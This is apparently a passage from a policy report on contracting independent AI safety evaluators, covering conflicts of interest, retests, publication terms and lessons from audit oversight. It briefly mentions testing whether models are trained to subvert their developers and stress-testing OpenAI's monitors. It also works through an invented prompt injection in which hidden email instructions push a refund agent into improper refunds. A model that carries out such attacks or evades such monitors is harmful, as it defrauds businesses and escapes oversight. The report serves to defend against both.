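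| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run at first, with a test of OpenAI's monitors to follow | Takes no money from AI companies | In an earlier risk report, developers approved which of their secrets METR could disclose |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI covers computing | One public report, with a full version for a board committee |

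### Scope and access

The contract should name the claim the evaluator will check and the exact system it applies to. This makes a vague report harder to write, because each claim needs an answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommended this design in September. OpenAI later asked Apollo to assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.

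A claim about "training" can still cover very different amounts of work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If the contract included a list of models and training stages, both sides could check such a complaint against it. The complaint is also mildly reassuring about Apollo, because it risked annoying a company that it relies on for access and whose monitor it is helping to repair.

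OpenAI chose the training run, but METR has more freedom within that limit because it is to set its own priorities. This arrangement suits an evaluator with nothing to sell. If the evaluator sells a filter, the contract should set a minimum effort for each risk. In a four-week test of the refund agent, for example, the contract might require the testers to spend at least one week on miscalculated refunds.

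Evaluators often discover partway through that they need something the contract didn't mention. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This term adds almost no work and shows readers what the evaluator could not examine.

If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Appeals need to be fast as well as independent, because six weeks contain only 30 working days and a two-week appeal would use up a third of them. A contract could allow three working days for each step and extend the evaluation by any time lost.

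Access to employees is more contentious. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

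OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control who discusses unreleased models. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like" access in September, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. An approved list is especially risky when the evaluator also sells fixes, because it may leave out engineers who would have preferred a different fix.

### Pay

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free model use, and never makes payment depend on the results, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline the money. Like Apollo's similar rule, OpenAI's rule does not cover a separate sale of a fix. It also lets a developer pay less by ending the work early, so the full fee should be due once testing starts.

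A clause for the refund agent could cover sales, free services and commissions together:

> Until 12 months after the final report, the evaluator and its affiliates will accept no money or other benefit from the company, or from anyone who supplies a fix for a reported fault, except the fee and the computing listed in the schedule.

The words "anyone who supplies a fix" extend the ban to referral commissions, which Florida's mould law also forbids.

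### Publication and redaction

OpenAI's terms on publication have improved in a year. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and made the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator bound by both clauses could not explain which terms had stopped it from publishing a finding.

In the 2026 pilots, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may still ask for confidential material to be removed. According to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that material can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

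Two restrictions could still hide a serious fault. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Under the 2025 excerpts, a model counted as non-public if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date, so an evaluator could wait for the release and then publish. That doesn't help if OpenAI never releases the model, and OpenAI might withhold a model because it is dangerous.

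The other restriction is that Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", which here means a statement by the developer, not an evaluator's signed conclusion. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people who know its systems best. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

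Giving the full report to a reader outside management helps guard against excessive redaction. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each developer. The developers approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The public, unlike each developer, could not compare the two texts.

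The contract can also let the company withhold details that would be dangerous to publish, but not those that are merely embarrassing. For the refund agent, the company could remove the text of the malicious emails, because a thief could use it, but not the severity rating or the fact that 38 of 200 attempts succeeded.

Confidentiality terms can also limit how an evaluator that sells products uses what it learns. The 2025 excerpts bar an assessor from using confidential information "commercially or otherwise" except to do its work for OpenAI, so a firm that learned how a developer's monitor fails could not use the details to improve its own monitor. This would be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have seen. A rule keeping the people who tested the developer's monitor off any competing product for a year would be easier to check.

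### Time to fix a fault before publication

Publishing an attack before the developer has fixed the fault could help criminals use it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Software security researchers similarly often give a maker 90 days to fix a fault before publishing it.

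The terms should set a fixed deadline for publishing the findings, or a developer can postpone bad news by never finishing the repair. If the fault is still dangerous at the deadline, the evaluator can disclose that it exists and how severe it is, but withhold the method for triggering it. The report should also keep the original severity rating after a successful repair. Otherwise readers will learn that the agent is safe now, but not how unsafe it was while customers were using it.

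An evaluator that sells fixes gains unusual leverage from a publication deadline. It can tell the client that a severe report will appear in 90 days and that its own filter takes only a week to install. The client may take this as a threat even if nobody intends one. The ban on sales should therefore cover the whole repair period, when the client is most anxious to buy.

### Who supplies the fix

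Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows how easily an assessment can become part of the repair. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire's main objective is to monitor, debug and align training runs. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who "will use their findings to make safety improvements". Goodfire will also use its own platform to look inside the models.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, the work is closer to remediation than to assurance, because OpenAI's researchers want to know what to change, whereas assurance is meant for outsiders.

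The work may still be very valuable. Faults are easiest to correct during training, and a company that studies the inside of models may notice problems that behavioural tests miss. OpenAI's researchers are also well placed to judge Goodfire's advice. To keep the benefit without confusing outsiders, OpenAI should not count this project as an independent assessment under the White House accord, and Goodfire should not later certify a model whose training it helped to debug.

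Mowshowitz also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable on its own. If the report is true, one large conflict of interest has shrunk, though Goodfire could still accept another offer.

For work that outsiders will rely on, the repair clause can be short:

> The company chooses who repairs a fault. The evaluator will not supply, design or recommend a particular fix, and will give the same information to every supplier the company names.

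The last part prevents the evaluator from favouring one repair firm by telling it more about the attack.

### Who retests

The original evaluator is usually the best choice for the retest if it sold no part of the repair, because it already understands the fault. METR, for example, recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, has agreed in principle to test them again, and sells no monitor of its own. A second round could show whether OpenAI's repairs worked, provided it included attacks OpenAI had not already seen.

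The contract should settle five points about the retest before anyone knows what the fault is:

1. The evaluator writes the pass criteria before the repair begins, as mould assessors do in Texas and New York.
2. It invents new attacks and keeps them from both the company and the repair firm.
3. It tests the version that customers will use, not a special copy.
4. It publishes every retest, including the failures.
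5. It receives the same fee whether the repair passes or fails.

If the company pays separately for each retest, an evaluator earns more by failing the first repair. The fifth point removes this incentive by having the company pay for two retests in advance, with no refund for an unused one.

### Disclosure of other business: AEF-1 and its critic

Many evaluators will want to use an existing standard for disclosure. The obvious candidate is the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman, who wrote the most detailed criticism of it so far, quotes three of its conditions:

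- The developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose any shares a competitor holds in it. None of these conditions specifically mentions fixes sold to the developer. The condition on control would not normally catch a filter contract, any more than it would catch an ordinary testing fee, because a supplier can earn money from a customer without the customer controlling it. A large filter contract would fall under the general duty to disclose potential conflicts, but an evaluator has to recognise it as a conflict first. A developer that adopts AEF-1 should therefore add a direct question:

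> In the past 24 months, has the evaluator or any affiliate sold, offered or discussed selling the developer anything that could reduce a risk within the scope of this evaluation? If so, what, when and for how much?

The word "discussed" brings in sales the evaluator is still hoping to make.

Bak-Coleman first objects that the employment question covers only current jobs, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. He gives three examples of people the question would miss. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. A co-author of a Transluce report that covered GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI. A third person left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.

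The first example is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures. METR accurately answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but disclosed the job talks anyway. This supports a defence of AEF-1, since its general condition can cover a conflict that the specific question does not. But disclosing the talks did not take the person off the evaluation. A contract can prevent this by requiring assessors to report job talks within two days and stop work on the evaluation unless the talks end.

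His objection about competitors is stronger. AEF-1's condition on control covers the developer under evaluation but not its rivals. That condition by itself would not prevent Anthropic from controlling an evaluator of OpenAI, although the evaluator would have to disclose Anthropic's shares. Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as his example, but notes that the public announcements show that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, not whether Anthropic has any control over it.

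When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI contract could likewise let a firm partly owned by a rival developer contribute technical analysis but have someone else set the severity ratings.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address future access, and the Transluce pilot illustrates the problem. After the six-week pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. So although Transluce takes no fee, it has future access to lose while it writes its first report. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the first report, with a short list of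 reasons for withdrawing, such as a security breach.

### Cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocol for the pilots covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Developers writing their own version need to decide separately how long to restrict sales and how long to restrict job moves, because the two carry different risks.

A sensible minimum for the ban on sales to the client is 12 months before and after the evaluation, as in the EU's Digital Services Act. The ban should also bind any company that buys the evaluator. Otherwise, a company that sells filters could buy the evaluator a month after an alarming report and try to sell its filters to the client.

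A long ban on staff moving between developers and evaluators could drive scarce experts out of evaluation. A developer could instead agree not to recruit the people assessing it until six months after the final report, and people who had left the developer within the past two years could give technical help but not decide the conclusions. The two-year restriction is shorter than the four-year period *PNAS* uses for disclosure, but disclosure burdens a person much less than exclusion does, so the contract can require the full four years of history to be public.

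### A dated example

In this invented engagement, the evaluator sells only tests, and a second firm repairs the refund agent.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The company and the evaluator sign the contract. The company pays the full fee, including two retests, to a trustee. |
| 1 February | The evaluator starts testing version 3.1 of the agent. |
| 12 February | The evaluator finds that hidden instructions work in 38 of 200 attempts and tells the company the same day. Clerks begin approving every refund by hand. |
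| 26 February | The evaluator delivers its report, severity rating and pass criteria. The 90 days before publication begin. |
| 12 March | The company chooses a repair firm that has no ties to the evaluator. |
| 2 April | The repair firm finishes version 3.2, which has an email filter. It has seen the original 200 attacks. |
| 5–23 April | The evaluator retests the agent. None of the original attacks works, but 9 of 300 new ones do. Version 3.2 fails. |
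| 7 May | The repair firm finishes version 3.3, which has a better filter and cannot open a customer's order history until the email has passed it. |
| 10–21 May | The evaluator runs another 300 new attacks. None works. |
| 27 May | The evaluator publishes its report, with the results of both retests. |

The April retest shows why new cases matter. The repair firm had built the filter around the 200 original attacks, and the filter blocked all of them. If the evaluator had retested only those attacks, it would have passed a filter that still let through 3% of new ones.

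The pass criterion was no successes in 300 new attempts. If 1% of such attacks succeeded, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, assuming the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would try. The evaluator also spends the last three days of each retest adapting its attacks to the filter, and reports those results separately because a percentage would mean little.

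Repeated retests weaken the evidence. A filter with a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The company could keep paying for retests until the filter passed. Limiting retests to two and publishing both results prevents this.

A filter could also pass by blocking nearly everything, so in each retest the evaluator sends the agent 500 ordinary customer emails. Under the contract, the filter may wrongly block at most 15 of them. Version 3.3 blocks 10. Without this check, the repair firm would have a reason to block honest customers' emails in order to stop thieves.

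The public report keeps the February severity rating, names the repair firm and gives the number of successful attacks in each round. The evaluator agrees to the company's request to remove the text of the emails but refuses to remove the failed retest.

### When only one firm can do both jobs

Suppose that only the evaluator knows how to build a filter against these attacks. Refusing its help would leave customers exposed, so the company buys the filter from the evaluator. Most of the dates can stay the same, but the company needs a second firm with general security skills to take over several of the decisions.

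The first change is that the contract fixes the price of any filter on 11 January, before testing starts. The evaluator then can't raise the price by frightening the company, although it still gains from making the sale. Between 26 February and 12 March, the second firm checks the severity rating against the logs and compares the filter with at least one remedy the evaluator doesn't sell, such as a cap on refunds. The company decides what to buy only after reading that review.

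On 26 February, before designing the filter, the evaluator also hands its attack tools to the second firm. The second firm uses them to generate new attacks, keeps those attacks secret and runs the April retest. It decides whether the filter passes and whether the company gets its money back.

A second firm can be the better choice for retesting even if it is less skilled and may miss a weakness that the specialists would have found, because skill helps only if the tester reports what it finds. Suppose the specialists would find a remaining hole 90% of the time but, because they built the filter, would report it in only half of those cases. They would expose 45% of bad filters. A second firm that finds the hole 60% of the time and always reports it would expose 60%.

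Using both is better still, and would expose 78% of bad filters if their chances of exposing a hole are independent. The company should read the two sets of results differently, though, because the filter's own makers lose money by admitting that it failed. If they report a failure, they are almost certainly right, but a pass from them adds little.

A shortage of independent testers should also influence which fix the company chooses. Only a specialist can judge whether a filter will catch an unfamiliar attack, but any competent tester can check that the agent refuses to refund more than $250 without approval. A refund cap that stops less than the filter may be the better purchase if outsiders can confirm that it works. Frontier developers have fewer such options, because nobody can cap a model's tendency to deceive the way a company can cap refunds. They may have to borrow a second team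 from a government institute or a university and give it enough time to learn the specialists' methods.

The certificate has to change as well. The evaluator can sign the original finding but not the result of the retest. An accurate statement for customers would be:

> The firm that found this fault also built the filter. A second firm, which has no financial interest in the filter, ran the retest using attack tools that the first firm supplied. None of the 300 attempted attacks succeeded.

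The company should set an end date for this arrangement. It could pay the second firm to learn the specialists' methods over the following year, then have that firm lead the 2028 evaluation. By then, the original evaluator would be only a supplier.

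## Checking whether the separation works

An evaluator can sign a contract that keeps testing separate from selling and still favour its own products. The company that hired it, or the board committee that reads its reports, needs a way to detect this. The cheapest check is to look for patterns in the evaluator's past work. Planting faults or inspecting the evaluator's files costs more but usually gives better evidence.

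### Warning signs

Any of these four patterns should prompt questions, but none proves bias, because each also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Severe findings cluster where the evaluator sells a fix | It built the product because those faults are serious, and its testers know them best | Ask outside reviewers to rate the same faults from the logs, without telling them who sells what |
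| The evaluator's own fixes nearly always pass the first retest | Its engineers understood the fault better than a rival would have | Have another firm try new attacks on the same fixes |
| The scope shrinks after a dispute | The developer dropped a product, or the access caused a real security problem | Find out who proposed the cut and whether it removed the disputed topic |
| The price is too low to cover the work | The evaluator has automated much of its testing, or is new and wants a reputation | Ask how many hours experts will spend, and what else the evaluator hopes to sell |

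The check on severity ratings needs only a few faults. In the refund case, suppose the testers rate 12 doubtful faults, and the email filter could stop six of them. The testers call five of those six severe, but only one of the other six. If outside reviewers reach similar ratings from the logs, the faults themselves explain the pattern. If the reviewers call three in each group severe, the testers' ratings are skewed towards faults the filter can stop.

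When an evaluation's scope shrinks, that more often suggests pressure from the client than the evaluator's wish to sell fixes. Apollo has publicly complained that OpenAI gave it an assignment that was too narrow. If its next assignment is even narrower, OpenAI may be punishing Apollo for complaining, or it may need different work. A written reason for each change of scope would help a board committee tell which explanation is right.

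Some warning signs are visible in a contract before any testing starts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has listed several for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its conclusion on how well a company protects its customers' data. Many companies prepare for these reports with software from a vendor that also introduces them to an auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about vendors that sell the examination as part of a package and set its price, impose a fixed deadline, or claim a right to observe the audit. It also warns about auditors that get most of their clients from one vendor, and about contracts that make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence.

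These terms matter even if the auditor sells no software. An auditor that relies on a vendor for clients has a reason to approve controls the vendor helped set up. An AI evaluator that gets most of its work through a company selling filters would be in the same position.

### What pass rates can show

An obvious statistical test is to compare how often systems pass their retests with evaluators that sell fixes and with evaluators that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators that sell fixes pass 60% of systems at the first retest and the others pass 40%. Even with a gap this large, a researcher would need about 97 retests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

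Frontier AI has too few developers for this comparison. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had four retests a year, and each kind of evaluator did half, collecting enough data would take about eight years. By then the models, the fixes and probably the evaluators would have changed. With one year's data, the chance of detecting the gap would be about 16%.

Even a clear gap would not prove bias, since the sellers' fixes may be better. Developers with simple faults may also prefer to buy the test and the fix together, while those with difficult faults look for a specialist.

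Having two firms retest the same systems is more informative. The second firm can repeat a random sample of the first firm's retests, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat. If the firms are equally strict, each is equally likely to be the one that passes a system when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about six systems, and the firm that sold the filter passed all six. If the firms were equally strict, the chance of that would be one-half to the power of six, or about 1.6%. If they disagree about three systems in ten, they would need to retest only about 20 systems to find six disagreements.

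The second firm may just be better at inventing attacks, so this result would not prove bias either. But both firms can rerun the attack behind each disagreement and argue about whether the filter's seller should have found it, which is a much narrower question than whether the seller is honest.

### Planting faults

A developer can learn more from a few tests if it knows some of the right answers in advance, as Schneider did when he loosened the Subaru's battery cable. In the refund case, an outside engineer could plant ten faults in a test copy of the agent. One might let a customer claim the same refund twice, and another might leave large refunds out of the logs. The evaluator would know that planted faults were possible, but not how many there were or where to look.

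Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good evaluator finds 90% of such faults. It would find six or fewer of the ten only about 1.3% of the time, so a score of six is strong evidence that the evaluator isn't that good. A high score is less conclusive, because an evaluator that finds only 60% of faults would still find seven or more of the ten about 38% of the time.

Planting more faults makes a good evaluator less likely to fail and a poor one less likely to pass by luck. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 15, the good evaluator would fail about 1.1% of the time and the poor one would pass about 13%.

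The total score shows how many faults an evaluator misses, but not whether its commercial interests explain the misses. To test this, the engineer could plant five faults that the evaluator's filter would stop and five that it wouldn't. Suppose the evaluator finds all five of the faults it can sell a fix for and only one of the others. If it were equally good at finding both kinds, six finds would split this way about 2.4% of the time. The cause may be skill rather than commercial interest, since people who build email filters may be better at finding email attacks. In either case, the developer learns which risks need a second evaluator.

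Planted faults can also reveal exaggeration. The engineer could add a few harmless oddities, such as hidden text that appears in the agent's logs but can't affect a refund. An evaluator that rates several of these as severe is either careless or too eager to raise the alarm.

At the retest, the developer could secretly disable the filter for one type of message in the test copy. If the filter's makers pass that copy, they either didn't test that type of message or didn't report what they found. This checks for the self-review threat more directly than any comparison of pass rates.

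The method's main weakness is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. An engineer can plant only faults that someone has already thought of, and a change to a few lines of code may be much easier to find than a habit a model learned in training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would find a new kind of deception. Testers may also start looking for signs of tampering, such as recently edited files, rather than for faults.

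The developer shouldn't choose which faults to plant alone, since it could pick easy ones to make a lenient evaluator look thorough. An outsider can choose them and leave a sealed list with a trustee before testing starts. The developer must also keep the planted faults out of the version that customers use, and the public report should count them separately from real ones.

### What audit inspections have achieved

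The largest body of evidence on outside inspection concerns company auditors. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, read the files from a selection of each firm's audits. They visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The most serious deficiency they report is that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, though the opinion may still have been correct.

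The effect of the inspections is hard to measure because every American firm that audits public companies is subject to them, which leaves no obvious comparison group. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared audits of foreign companies listed in the United States. These companies need auditors that the PCAOB can inspect, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux found that audits were better where the PCAOB had access, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect.

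In *Public Audit Oversight*, Gipper and colleagues compared companies whose auditors became subject to inspections at different times. Once the new oversight applied, investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This is evidence that confidence in audits rose, but it doesn't directly show that the audits became more accurate.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how auditors responded to criticism. Auditors of many American companies must say whether the company's internal controls, the checks that keep errors out of its accounts, are effective. In 2009 and 2010 regulators suspected that auditors were missing serious weaknesses, and the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at this work. DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of each audit firm's inspected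 audits that had deficiencies in this work between 2010 and 2013. They then examined whether the firm later reported more control weaknesses, allowing for lasting differences between audit firms and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

Firms that received heavier criticism became stricter. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion on a client's controls was 2.0% for a firm with few reported deficiencies (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for one with many (the 90th). The published version of the paper reports the same response.

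After harsh inspections, auditors became more likely to give adverse opinions to companies that had in fact misstated their accounts, which suggests they weren't just protecting themselves by criticising more clients regardless of merit. Fees also rose at the audit firms inspected annually, which is consistent with their doing more work. The PCAOB doesn't choose audits at random, so the deficiencies it finds may not represent a firm's usual work.

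These studies are good evidence that inspections make auditors more careful. They don't show whether inspections reduce the bias that comes from selling other services, because none of them compares auditors that sold such services with auditors that didn't.

Inspections also work less well when people can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined accounting firms' reviews of their own staff. Teams could often predict which audits reviewers would pick, and put extra effort into those. After a good rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort, but after a bad one, they worked harder on that client's later audits. A company checking an AI evaluator should therefore randomly select which projects to review, and do so only after the evaluator has finished them.

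### When the inspector's own results look odd

The PCAOB's latest reports show why someone also has to check the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in three years. The article estimates a one in 14,000 chance that luck explains the latest fall across the four firms.

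The statistics rule out luck but don't show the cause. The auditors may have improved a great deal, or the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. An audit firm can also challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them. The dates on the four reports were up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The blog post suggests that some firms got findings removed, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

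It suggests that companies ask their auditor which findings appeared in the draft inspection report but not the final one, and why. A board committee at an AI company could ask its evaluator the same question. The answer will be more reliable if the contract requires the evaluator to give the committee a dated copy of its draft findings when it gives them to management.

### Watching certifiers at work

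Accreditors, the bodies that check certifiers, review records and watch audits. An accreditor first visits the certifier's office to examine its procedures, staff qualifications, conflict-of-interest records and a sample of its past work. It then sends an assessor to watch the certifier's staff audit a client on site, a practice called witnessing. The assessor doesn't repeat the audit. If the certifier falls short, it must correct the problem, and the accreditor can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. The accreditor repeats these checks periodically while the certifier stays accredited.

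Witnessing could reveal things about an AI evaluator that would not appear in a report. An assessor sitting with the refund agent's testers would see whether they followed up an odd refund total or went straight back to the email attacks that their firm's filter stops. The assessor could also ask the testers why they had rated a doubtful fault as severe, while they still remembered their reasons.

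But the testers know someone is watching, so they may work as carefully as the accounting teams that expected a review. An assessor also sees only a few jobs. Accreditors usually charge the certifiers they supervise, which recreates the client-pays problem one level up, although a certifier normally has fewer accreditors to choose from than a company has certifiers.

### Copied work

Checking one job at a time can miss a firm that gives every client the same report. In an extreme case of copied audit work, the SEC charged the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner in May 2024 with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings (SEC, 2024). According to the SEC's order, staff took files from a client's earlier audit, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The files recorded planning meetings that never happened and reviews that nobody had done.

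Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients used BF Borgers' work in their filings. The SEC found that the work behind at least 75% of those filings broke audit standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and both accepted a permanent ban from auditing for SEC filings.

The SEC did not accuse BF Borgers of favouring clients that bought other services, so the case offers little evidence about that conflict. But it shows that an auditor can invent its evidence for more than two years under a regulator with far greater powers than anyone has over AI evaluators. The ban took effect at once, and SEC staff explained in a statement that the firm could no longer audit or review any of its clients' filings. Those clients needed a new auditor, which is another reason for an AI developer to keep a second evaluator available.

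Comparing files is a simple way to catch copying. The AICPA runs a peer-review programme in which accountants from one firm check another firm's work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who suspects a problem should usually pick about five engagements led by different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures suggest that the auditor did not adapt its work to each client. For some reviews, a specialist then checks the reviewer's conclusion.

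The AICPA had reason to worry. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described vendors that promised SOC 2 reports within weeks or hours and sent clients to small networks of auditors. A director at Schellman, the audit firm Desai runs, complained of reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheaper firms. The vendors say their tools make the reports more affordable and efficient.

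### The Delve allegations

A month later, an anonymous author made much more serious allegations about one vendor, Delve (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author claimed to work for a former client of the start-up, which sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments. The main allegation was that Delve both prepared its clients and wrote the conclusions that were supposed to come from independent auditors, and that the auditors then signed them with little or no checking.

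DeepDelver based this on a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 draft SOC 2 reports. The same sentence describing the client's security appeared in 493 of them. Some drafts already contained the auditor's test results and verdict before the client had supplied a description of its own systems. All 259 reports that covered a period of several months stated that the client had had no security incidents, in a sentence with the same word missing. DeepDelver also wrote that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and added a second certification and 200 hours of security testing.

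Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it does not issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test each client's controls and write the final opinion. It also said that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its pre-filled documents are only starting points for clients to edit.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also described the posts as a smear campaign by an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its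 data. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory by April, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".

Delve's explanation, shared templates, can easily account for hundreds of companies describing their security in the same words. It accounts less well for identical test results, particularly results that appear before the client has described its systems. But the leaked documents were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have done the tests and corrected the text before signing. The auditors' working papers would settle this, because they should show who tested what, and when.

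A buyer of AI evaluations can ask for the same kind of evidence, such as logs that record the time of each attack, the version of the system tested and the tester's name. Such logs are hard to produce from a template. The buyer could also compare several of the evaluator's reports to see whether the evaluator adapts its tests to each system or repeats the ones its own product passes.

An auditor's credentials are not a substitute for checking whether the separation works. Scape, a Delve customer, noted in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its auditor had undergone AICPA peer review, but it still ordered a new independent review.
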